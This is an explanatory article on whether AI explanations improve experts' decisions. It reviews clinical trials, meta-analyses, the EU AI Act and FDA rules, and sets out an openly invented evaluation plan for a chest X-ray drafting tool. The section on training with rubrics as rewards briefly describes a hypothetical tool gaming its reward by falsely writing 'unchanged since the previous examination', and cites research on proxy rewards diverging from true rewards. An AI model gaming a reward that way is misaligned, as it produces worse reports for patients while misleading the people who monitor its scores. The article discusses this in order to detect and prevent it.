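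Even very experienced experts can over-rely on a system. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The suggestions came without explanations, which many people hope would have helped the radiologists spot the wrong ones.

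### What an explanation could be worth

Before testing whether explanations improve experts' decisions, a researcher can calculate how much they could improve them. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) present a method based on decision theory, using the example of a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if the patient is healthy. Not ordering one scores a fixed amount in between, say 0.5. The physician should then order a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above 0.5.

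Suppose 40 per cent of patients have the disease and the physician knows nothing else. Ordering a biopsy for everyone gives an average of 0.4 and ordering none gives 0.5, so the best possible result is 0.5. Now suppose the X-rays and records divide the patients into two equal groups, in which 70 and 10 per cent have the disease. An ideal reasoner would order biopsies only for the first group and average

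0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.60

The improvement of 0.10 is the value of the information. Guo and colleagues also call it the theoretical value of an explanation, because the most an explanation can do is help someone use all the information in the case. This value depends on the task, not the explanation. If it is close to zero, no explanation can help much, except by helping people who do worse than they would by treating every patient the same.

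The human-complementary value is the part that physicians do not already capture. Suppose that, without an explanation, they recommend biopsies for half of the patients. Suppose also that 60 per cent of this half and 20 per cent of the rest have the disease. An ideal reasoner who knew only these recommendations would follow them and average 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. That leaves 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05 for an explanation to add.

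An experiment measures the behavioural value, which is the average result of physicians who receive the explanation minus that of physicians who receive only the case and the prediction. If these averages are 0.57 and 0.55, the behavioural value is 0.02, or two-fifths of the 0.05 that was available.

When Guo and colleagues applied the method to hospital data, the theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what a reasoner could achieve without looking at individual patients. They compared two feature attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, with two kinds of explanation that showed a similar patient. The similar patients contained more information about the disease than the attributions did, but both contained far less than the full case. No physicians took part, and the researchers instead used a rule to derive physicians' decisions from radiology reports. The human-complementary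 value was also about 0.12, which would mean that these decisions contained almost no useful information, but this probably reflects the rule.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation is worthless to an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the prediction. The software computes the explanation from these two things, so the reasoner could work it out too. In symbols,

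P(disease | input, prediction, explanation) = P(disease | input, prediction)

and if the probability stays the same, so does the best decision. Even the prediction adds nothing for a reasoner who has all the information the model used.

This ideal reasoner knows exactly how every detail of an X-ray relates to disease, which no radiologist does. An explanation may therefore help a radiologist by pointing out a missed shadow or making a pattern easier to use. A similar patient with a known diagnosis may also teach the radiologist something about the disease that the reasoner is assumed to know already. An explanation could also help people who judge the probability correctly but then choose badly. The proof therefore leaves open whether explanations are useful in practice, but it implies that any benefit depends on the limitations of the people who use them.

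Guo and colleagues reanalysed two older experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did poorly without explanations. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The confidence intervals for real and random highlights overlap (7 to 13 points and 3 to 10), so the benefit may not have depended much on which words the software highlighted. Perhaps highlights of any kind made people more willing to follow the AI.

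In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the effects of various explanations ranged from −2 points to +1. The participants' decisions without explanations already captured nearly all the information in the explanations. Guo and colleagues say the framework would have predicted this disappointing result, but they applied it when they already knew the result, so a prediction made before an experiment would be a better test.

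### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It combines 370 separate results from 106 experiments in 74 papers, though Guo and colleagues describe it as a meta-analysis of 370 studies. Each experiment had to report how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

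People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Nearly half of the results came from conditions with explanations, and people with AI did not do significantly better in these conditions than in the others on either comparison.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns explanations. The experiments with explanations may have used harder tasks or different participants than those without. Participants ranged from doctors to students and paid online workers. The average effect can also be near zero because some explanations helped and others did harm. However, Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that compared explanations with predictions alone and also found no additional benefit.

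Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. With fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate and the AI was 73 per cent accurate, and together they reached only 69 per cent. People who are good at a task are probably also better at noticing when the AI is wrong. If so, experts will find it harder to catch errors as AI systems overtake them, which is when they would most want explanations.

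A later analysis of the same papers suggests that explanations may need feedback to be useful. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) found that only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the correct answers as they went along. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations (0.11 to 0.48). With explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

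This makes sense, because someone who never learns the right answer cannot find out which explanations tend to accompany wrong ones. But the second estimate comes from only 24 results, and no study had assigned feedback at random. Clinicians may also wait months to learn the outcome of a case, so a gain in an experiment with immediate feedback might not carry over to their work.

### Biased advice with heatmaps

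The best-known trial with clinicians, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether explanations protect against a flawed model. It recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They diagnosed two patients alone and six with AI predictions, three of which came from a deliberately biased model. The researchers randomly chose about half of the participants to also see heatmaps explaining the predictions.

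The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as bone density, instead of the lungs. Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0 per cent accurate. The table shows how the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points with 95 per cent intervals.

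| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have undone more than half of the damage or made it slightly worse. They did not undo all of it, since clinicians with heatmaps were still well below their unaided accuracy. The heatmaps in this trial faithfully revealed the flaw, but many clinicians evidently did not realise that bright patches on the bones were a reason to distrust a prediction about the lungs.

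Heatmaps have added little in other experiments too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate alone, 87.7 per cent with AI predictions, and 88.5 per cent with both predictions and heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

### Written explanations from language models

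Prose might do better than heatmaps because it can give reasons that an expert can check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They had 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' experience, each diagnose the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

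| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy (first answer) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
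| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 7.2 points higher (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors, but the table offers little support for this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. They also followed right diagnoses 94 per cent of the time even when the reasoning was wrong, so if they were checking the reasoning, they seldom acted on what they found.

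Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation, because GPT-4's diagnoses were also more accurate when it was asked to reason step by step. When the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4 got equally right or wrong in all three formats, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this excludes the cases in which AI support made the most difference. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's errors. The list of five gives clearer reason for caution. Radiologists who saw it followed most of the wrong first answers, perhaps because five named options make it seem that nothing else is possible.

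Citations are another way to make written advice easier to check. Chanda and colleagues asked 46 physicians from 21 countries, all working in dermatology, to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer alongside passages from textbooks and guidelines, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

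| Did any citation seem to support the AI's answer? | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the citations seemed to support the AI's answer, physicians were more likely to accept good advice and far less likely to resist bad advice. The second row has only 48 decisions, and the physicians rated the citations after seeing the AI's answer, so those already persuaded by it may have rated them more generously. The study also had no group that saw the answers without citations. It therefore shows that perceived support was associated with deference, but not that adding citations causes deference.

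The same counts make the physicians' deference look more reasonable than the 35 per cent suggests. In the 144 cases where a citation seemed supportive and only one side was right, the AI was right in 121, or 84 per cent. The physicians ended up right in 101 of the 144, or 70 per cent, so they would have been more accurate if they had always followed the AI. They could not tell from the citations which 23 cases the AI had got wrong. A general warning to be more sceptical might therefore have lost more right answers than it saved. They needed a way to distinguish a passage that proves an answer from one that is only about the same disease.

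The most favourable result comes from a task in which readers could check the argument themselves. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60 per cent of the time. They were 48.5 per cent accurate with its predictions alone, 55.5 per cent with explanations written by experts and 72.5 per cent with explanations from a language model. Those who saw the language model's explanations also recovered from wrong predictions most often, but only 47.5 per cent of the time. Everything needed to answer an LSAT question is on the page, whereas a dermatologist may need information that is not, such as whether a guideline applies to a particular patient.

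Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation must let people verify the advice to be useful. Guo and colleagues disagree, arguing that people can benefit from information that doesn't help them check the advice on a particular case. For instance, if radiologists learn that a system is often wrong about a certain kind of scan, they can give more weight to their own reading. The LSAT result fits Fok and Weld's view but does not rule out that of Guo and colleagues.

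*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three trials, from 2024 to 2026, that compared physicians using AI chatbots with physicians using conventional resources. The first found no significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning, and the later two found improvements in patient care and diagnosis. None of the trials isolated the effect of an explanation, so they do not show whether explanations help physicians decide. The same paper cites a study in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses presented to them, even though the explanations contained errors.

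### Why ratings of trust and satisfaction are poor substitutes

Asking experts whether they like an explanation is much easier than measuring their decisions. But more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which even random citations increased people's trust in a language model's answers.

Ratings can also miss differences in how much explanations help, or favour the less effective design. The radiologists in the GPT-4 experiment found all three formats about equally helpful, although those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites experiments in which designs that made people think harder about AI advice reduced over-reliance but received lower ratings.

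Confidence has a similar problem. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were 62.5 per cent accurate when an AI system suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0 per cent when it suggested the wrong one, but their confidence did not follow the system's accuracy. Participants in the ultrasound study became slightly more confident after seeing explanations, but their trust in the model did not rise. Their comfort with the idea of using such models at work fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 by the end.

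People's ratings of explanations sometimes match how much the explanations help them. In the ultrasound study, participants who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more in accuracy (a correlation of 0.74), and the LSAT participants gave their highest ratings to the explanations that helped most. However, Nicolson and colleagues cite another study in which clinicians' ratings of usefulness were unrelated to how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions. An evaluator can find out whether ratings match the actual effect only by measuring decisions, and then no longer needs the ratings as a substitute.

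### What should the expert do with it?

Most of these experiments let experts do little more than accept or reject a suggestion. At work, they can also order a test or ask a colleague. Researchers who study actionability ask which of these actions each piece of an explanation should make possible.

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers. The doctors imagined using an AI system to choose a drug dose for a patient whom other doctors were also treating, and the teachers imagined using one to place students in courses. Each looked at a mock screen and described what they would want to know and what they would do next. The researchers used the interviews to compile a catalogue linking 12 categories of information to 60 actions. Some actions are taken within the system, such as opening a patient's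 record, and others outside it, such as calling a pharmacist. The rest are changes in the user's thinking, such as trusting the output more.

A developer can use the catalogue to state what each part of an explanation is for and then test whether it serves that purpose. Suppose a dosing system lists the information it used. If the list omits another drug the patient takes, the doctor should notice and call the pharmacist. An experiment could leave the drug off the list in a random half of the cases and count the calls in each half. If doctors called equally often in both halves, the list would not be serving its purpose, even if they found it clear.

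The catalogue is based on what 14 people said they would do in an imagined situation, with a screen that did not respond to them. Counting a change of mind as an action also risks measuring trust again, as trust ratings do. One doctor, asked what action the information would lead to, answered, "I think I would trust the application more." Not every action is helpful, either, since an unnecessary call to the pharmacist wastes time.

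The decision framework can include actions besides doing or not doing a biopsy. Evaluators could add "ask for the earlier mammogram" or "consult a colleague", assign values to each action's drawbacks and benefits, and measure whether explanations lead experts to choose better actions. Such an experiment would come closer to testing the know-how that labels leave out.

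## Building these evaluations into AI development

Suppose a company wants to build a tool that drafts chest X-ray reports. The tool receives a new X-ray, any earlier ones and the referring doctor's note, and writes a draft that a radiologist edits and signs. For each finding, it marks a region of the image and gives its reasons in a sentence. The table shows one way to test the tool, from the first interviews to daily use. Its numbers are invented.

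| Stage | Who judges | Cases | Expert hours | What would stop or change the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 6 radiologists, 2 referring doctors | 8 interviews about recent cases | 12 | Nobody can say what they would do with an explanation |
| Labels and criteria | 3 radiologists working separately | 300 X-rays, 100 drafts | 105 | Agreement on a criterion (alpha) is below 0.67 |
| Accuracy | Software, using the labels and CT scans | 300 X-rays, 93 collapsed lungs | 0 | The tool misses two or more collapsed lungs, or does nearly as well without the image |
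| Explanations | Software, using regions outlined by 2 radiologists | 200 X-rays | 20 | Marked regions move when the image barely changes, or hiding them leaves the draft the same |
| Blind grading | 3 radiologists new to the project | 200 drafts, 200 human reports | 100 | Drafts contain more serious errors than human reports |
| Usefulness | 44 radiologists | 40 drafts each, 10 of them wrong | 147 | Explanations don't help radiologists catch errors |
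| Silent run | 2 radiologists new to the project | 150 disagreements from 1,000 patients | 50 | Serious errors are more common than in earlier tests |
| Daily use | 1 outside radiologist | 50 drafts a month | 8 a month | Serious errors become more common |

The plan tests the tool on 93 collapsed lungs and allows one miss, instead of using the 60 cases without a miss suggested earlier. Passing either test gives the same confidence in the tool, but a good tool is more likely to pass the larger one. A tool with a true miss rate of 1 per cent has a 55 per cent chance of passing the 60-case test and a 76 per cent chance of passing the 93-case test.

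### Requirements that someone can test

Developers find it hard to say what they want from an explanation. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) observed eight practitioners at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck as they tried to do this for a real driver-assistance feature, Active Side Guard Assist. (RE is requirements engineering, the work of finding out and recording what a system must do.) The practitioners thought aloud as they collected requirements, wrote them down and checked them, trying three standard techniques at each step.

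The participants had no shared idea of what an explanation was. In brainstorming sessions they moved on to performance and safety, which were easier to measure. When they wrote requirements down, they didn't know how to make them testable. When they checked the requirements, they often discussed whether the wording was clear instead of whether an explanation would help a driver. One technique raised legal duties, but no lawyer was present to interpret them.

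These are early results from the first of three phases. Habiba and colleagues have not yet built their planned improved process or tested it with practitioners. They also did not ask the same eight people to write requirements for something else, so some of the difficulties may affect any vague requirement. The chain of problems they describe is still plausible, because nobody can check a requirement that doesn't specify what should happen.

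For the X-ray tool, "If the tool had no earlier X-ray, the draft states this and the radiologist looks for one" is a much more useful requirement than "explanations should be clear", because an evaluator can remove the earlier image and count how many radiologists search for it. Developers can find ideas for similar requirements in the catalogue by Mansi and colleagues, which links information to actions.

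Radiologists may also have questions about the tool that no explanation of a single draft can answer, such as whether the training data included X-rays from portable machines. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, offer a bank of 112 questions about the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the quality of the model and its outputs. They observe that engineers often consider a model explained once they have handed over a ranking of influential variables, while the people who have to act on its outputs want to know whether they can trust the data in all conditions. The bank is a good way to find forgotten requirements, but the company would still have to learn which answers change what radiologists do.

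### Criteria that change during grading

Even careful requirements will change once experts see real drafts. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues called this problem criteria drift. They asked nine industry practitioners to grade a language model's outputs with a tool that also suggested criteria. The participants added criteria when they met mistakes they had not expected, and reinterpreted existing ones. People need to grade some outputs before they can settle the criteria for grading them.

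Suppose the radiologists start with the criterion "mentions every abnormality". After grading 30 drafts, they notice that the tool lists so many harmless signs of ageing that a reader could overlook a nodule. They change the criterion to "mentions every abnormality that could affect care". The new criterion is better, but the first 30 grades measure something different from the later ones.

*ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) shows something similar with automated scores. The study gave 16 people, mostly doctoral students, explanations that a model had written for its answers about images, each with three automated scores. One score counted the relevant things in the picture that the explanation mentioned. After looking at examples, one participant wanted to weight those things by importance, and another pointed out that a good explanation may need common knowledge that is not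 in the picture. The study was not designed to measure criteria drift, and each session with the scores lasted only ten minutes, so it can't show how long people go on revising their criteria.

The company can plan for drift by splitting the 100 drafts in half. The radiologists grade the first 50, changing the criteria as they like, and then regrade them using the final wording. Next, they grade the other 50, and the company uses those grades to measure how well the radiologists agree. After that, the criteria stay fixed until blind grading is over, for the same reason that Forum AI freezes its standards.

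A later version of the tool may make new kinds of mistakes, so the criteria will eventually have to change again. When they do, the company should grade some old drafts under both the old and the new criteria. If those drafts score 82 under the old criteria and 76 under the new ones, 6 points of any later drop in scores come from the change in criteria, not from the tool.

### Testing the explanations in order

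*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) proposes an order for testing explanations in medical imaging. The first test is consistency, which means the explanation should stay much the same when the image changes slightly. The next two are plausibility, measured by comparing the explanation with what experts marked, and fidelity, the paper's word for faithfulness. Developers can run these three tests on existing images. Only explanations that pass all three go on to the fourth test, usefulness, which needs a study with medical professionals.

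All four authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. However, the journal version, *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the agency's views or policy. A company that follows the framework therefore has no assurance that the FDA will accept the results.

Lago and colleagues tried the first three tests on 150 artificial mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. They compared heatmaps from Eigen CAM, which shows the main patterns in a network's internal activity, and Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network and measures the effect. Both heatmaps changed noticeably when the researchers lowered the simulated radiation dose or rotated the image, although the network's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM matched the lesions better and did better on fidelity. The researchers did not test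 usefulness, and they set no pass marks because they think each application needs its own.

One of their measures is intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If the tool and a radiologist each mark 100 pixels and 60 of those pixels overlap, the result is 60 / 140 = 0.43. The company could also use it to measure consistency, by shifting the image a few pixels and comparing the regions the tool marks before and after.

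The order saves money, but the company shouldn't apply it too strictly. Suppose the tool's explanation for a pneumonia finding highlights a label in the corner of the X-ray. The explanation is implausible, so it would fail the second test and never reach the third. But the tool may have learned to read the label, in which case the explanation is faithful and has exposed a serious fault. *Evaluating Explainability* gives a similar example and recommends assessing plausibility and fidelity independently, which is hard to reconcile with using one as a filter for the other. The company should test the fidelity of implausible explanations too, because the result shows whether it has to repair the model or the explanation method. A faithful explanation means the fault is in the model.

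Consistency has a similar problem, because a method that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly consistent. A heatmap that changes may also be correct, since a model can start to rely on something else without its accuracy changing.

One of the framework's examples of high fidelity is also doubtful. When the researchers hid the most strongly highlighted region, the heatmap changed a lot but the prediction did not, and they took the changed heatmap as a sign of fidelity. By the deletion tests described earlier, the unchanged prediction would count against the explanation, because the model evidently didn't need the highlighted region.

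For the X-ray tool, the company could require that hiding the marked region removes the finding from the draft in at least 80 per cent of cases, and that hiding a random region of the same size does so in at most 10 per cent. Hiding part of an image makes it unnatural, so a useful second test would use pairs of artificial images that differ only in whether a lesion is present. To test the sentence of reasons, the company could check whether readers can use it to predict the tool's draft for a slightly different patient.

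### Automated scores between expert reviews

The company will probably use automated judges for versions of the tool released between expert reviews, as other developers do. Hossain and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop or study AI: five research scientists at large technology companies, two doctoral students and two professors. All nine described automated scores as increasingly popular for this kind of work. The industry scientists almost always defaulted to them because they needed quick results and could rarely wait for human grades. The academics were more willing to collect human grades, and one professor compared a small set of human grades with the automated scores.

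Several of the nine interviewees were uneasy about the scores. One said the most important problem was "making sense of the score", and another trusted a score if it matched their own judgement. A third said their team looked only at samples of the data, which they called "not very satisfactory". Nine people are too few to show how common these practices are, and three of them had never had to evaluate explanations directly. Still, these 2026 interviews suggest that the checks on automated judges described earlier are far from routine.

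To make checking easier, Hossain and colleagues built a program that lets people filter explanations by their scores and see how each score was calculated. In ten minutes, the 16 participants found an average of 2.4 possible problems using the program and 1.7 using a plainer, spreadsheet-like display. Nobody verified that these were real problems. In one of the examples, a model described a cow and a sheep as helping each other when the right answer was that they were competing for food. The explanation received full marks on one automated measure because it mentioned both animals.

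Participants looked at about six explanations in ten minutes. At that speed, checking 1,000 would take about 28 hours, so the company will have to sample. The sample should not be limited to drafts with low scores, because that would not show which errors the judge misses. Suppose an automated judge flags 100 of 1,000 drafts, and a radiologist finds serious errors in 40 of them. The radiologist also checks a random 90 of the other 900 and finds serious errors in 3. That suggests about 30 of the unflagged drafts have serious errors, so the judge caught only 40 of roughly 70.

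### From blind grading to daily use

In the blind grading stage, radiologists who did not work on the project compare the tool's drafts with human reports on the same patients. They count serious errors separately, so that good style cannot make up for a missed cancer. Even if they find no serious errors in 200 drafts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent. A company that needs to rule out a lower rate needs more cases.

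The usefulness trial compares radiologists who see the draft alone with radiologists who also see the explanation. Suppose those without explanations catch 60 per cent of the wrong drafts, and the company wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement to 75 per cent. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of readings of wrong drafts needed in each group:

7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² = 149

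The factor 7.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detection and the usual 5 per cent significance level. If each radiologist reads ten wrong drafts, each group needs 22 radiologists. It would need only 15 if the readings were independent, but one person's readings resemble each other. By the formula given earlier for correlated judges, ten readings with a correlation of 0.05 are equivalent to only 6.9 independent ones. A study with ten radiologists in total would detect the same improvement only about a quarter of the time, and the company might then wrongly conclude that its explanations don't work.

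If the explanations do not help, the company can release the tool without them, provided the drafts alone are safe. If radiologists catch fewer errors with explanations, the company should remove the explanations. The 30 correct drafts show whether explanations make radiologists delete correct findings.

Next, the tool writes drafts for 1,000 real patients in a hospital, but nobody treating them sees the drafts. Software picks out cases where the draft and the signed report disagree, and two radiologists review them without being told which text came from the tool. This can reveal whether the hospital's machines or patients differ from those in the earlier tests.

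Once radiologists start using the tool, the company can learn about its errors from their corrections. But a draft that a busy radiologist signs unchanged may still be wrong, so the company also needs independent readings of a random sample. If it samples fifty drafts a month and 2 per cent of all drafts contain a serious error, more than a third of the monthly samples will contain none. Even if the error rate doubles, 13 per cent will contain none. The company should therefore combine several months of samples before it concludes that the tool is still safe, but investigate even one serious error immediately.

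### Training on experts' reasons

So far, experts have only tested the tool. Their judgements can also help to train it, and one method is to correct the features that a model relies on. In explanatory interactive learning, a model shows an expert its prediction and an explanation, and the expert marks anything it should have ignored. Developers then train the model again with an extra penalty:

total loss = error on the labels + λ × influence of the marked features

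The developer chooses λ, which sets the penalty's weight. In 2017 Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez tested a penalty of this kind on images of handwritten digits. They added a small grey square to each image, and in the training images the square's shade indicated the digit. A network trained without the penalty learned to use the shade and did much worse on test images where the shades were random. Penalising the network for relying on the squares restored most of its accuracy.

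That is good evidence because the researchers measured accuracy after the shortcut had stopped working. A better-looking heatmap would not have been enough, because developers can tune a network to produce one, as in the chest X-ray experiment described earlier. So if radiologists teach the X-ray tool to ignore labels in the corner, the company should change the labels and check that the drafts stay the same. Experts can correct only the shortcuts that the explanations reveal.

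Another method uses rubrics as rewards. A model writes several answers to the same question, an automated judge scores each one against a rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Anisha Gunjal and colleagues tried this on medical questions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) and reported a relative improvement of up to 28 per cent on part of HealthBench, compared with training on a single overall rating. A rise from 0.25 to 0.32, for example, is a relative improvement of 28 per cent. A language model wrote the training rubrics with the help of reference answers. Since HealthBench also uses rubrics and an automated grader, the result doesn't show that physicians would see an equally large improvement.

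Training on a score also makes the score less trustworthy, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the rubric for the X-ray tool rewards comparison with earlier images. The tool may learn to write "unchanged since the previous examination" for patients who have no earlier images, which raises its score but makes its reports worse. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this effect by training models against an imperfect copy of a reward whose true value they could calculate. As training went on, the copy's score kept rising, while the true reward first rose and then fell.

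The company can watch for this by having radiologists grade a few drafts from each stage of training against criteria that the training never used. If the reward rises while the radiologists' grades fall, training has gone too far. Developers also need to keep the cases for blind grading out of training, and to use new cases for the next test once they have used the results to improve the tool.

Radiologists' edits can provide free training data, but the signed reports keep any errors the radiologists miss. If 5 per cent of drafts contain an error and radiologists correct 60 per cent of these, 2 per cent of signed reports still contain one of the tool's errors. A model trained on those reports would learn to treat the errors as correct.

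### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets general requirements for explanations. *Article 13* requires that users of high-risk systems can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limits, but they have to describe its ability to explain its output only "where applicable". *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output.

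Neither article specifies a test of explanations, a number of experts or a pass mark. A warning in the instructions about over-reliance might make radiologists aware of the problem, but the experiments described earlier suggest that many would still accept wrong drafts. A usefulness trial would show whether the oversight works, but neither article explicitly requires one.

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of some decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation using the AI system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, but not a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. So a patient would probably have no right under this article to an explanation of the X-ray tool's part in a diagnosis.

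The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties in Articles 13 and 14. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The amendment did not postpone the right in Article 86, which therefore applies from 2 August 2026, the general date given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. It is less clear how much effect that right has at present, because the amendment also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

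In the United States, some software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets this exemption. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that one condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation and do not have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that software for time-critical decisions may fail this condition, and that the FDA has not defined "time-critical".

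The X-ray tool could not use the exemption anyway, because the law excludes software that analyses medical images. For a tool that could, the condition is that professionals are able to review the reasons. It does not require evidence that they do so, or that they notice when the reasons are bad.

In January 2025, the FDA published nonbinding draft guidance for AI tools that are medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It includes an appendix on usability evaluation and an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model does and how well. *If Your AI Can't Explain Itself, Can FDA Authorize It?*, in the trade publication MedTech Intelligence, argues that the agency's documents add up to an explainability standard, though it acknowledges that no separate guidance on explainability exists. This is the publication's interpretation, so a company would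 be wise to ask the FDA what evidence it expects.

The rules for updates are more concrete. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can describe planned changes and how it will test them, then make the approved changes without a new application each time. The company could include the consistency and fidelity tests in that plan, because an update can change what the explanations show without changing accuracy.

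### Paying experts and keeping them independent

The plan for the X-ray tool takes 434 hours of experts' time before release. At an assumed $200 an hour, that costs about $87,000, and the monthly checks add about $20,000 a year. The usefulness trial takes a third of the hours before release, which is the main reason to test explanations by computer first. If the explanations have an even chance of failing those tests, spending 20 hours on outlines saves an average of 73 hours of the trial.

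A small company that cannot recruit 44 radiologists could share a trial with several hospitals, or release the tool without explanations and make no claim that explanations help. Having only one person label X-rays or grade drafts would be a poor way to save money, because the company could not tell how much its results depend on that person.

Independence matters most in the later stages. Radiologists who helped design the tool know what it is supposed to do, which makes them good at finding early faults but may also make them forgiving, so the plan brings in new people for blind grading and the silent run. Because the company still pays these people and they may hope for more work, a hospital or university could choose the graders and keep the test cases. The graders' pay should not depend on the result. Radiologists may also have a stake in whether a tool that does part of their job succeeds,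 so the published results should state who the graders were and who paid them.

Independent graders are of little use if the company can ignore them. Before each stage begins, the company should write down which results would stop the work, and let someone whose bonus does not depend on the release date decide whether to stop. If it later decides a limit was too strict, it can publish the old limit, the new one and the reason for the change, so hospitals can judge whether the tool passed.
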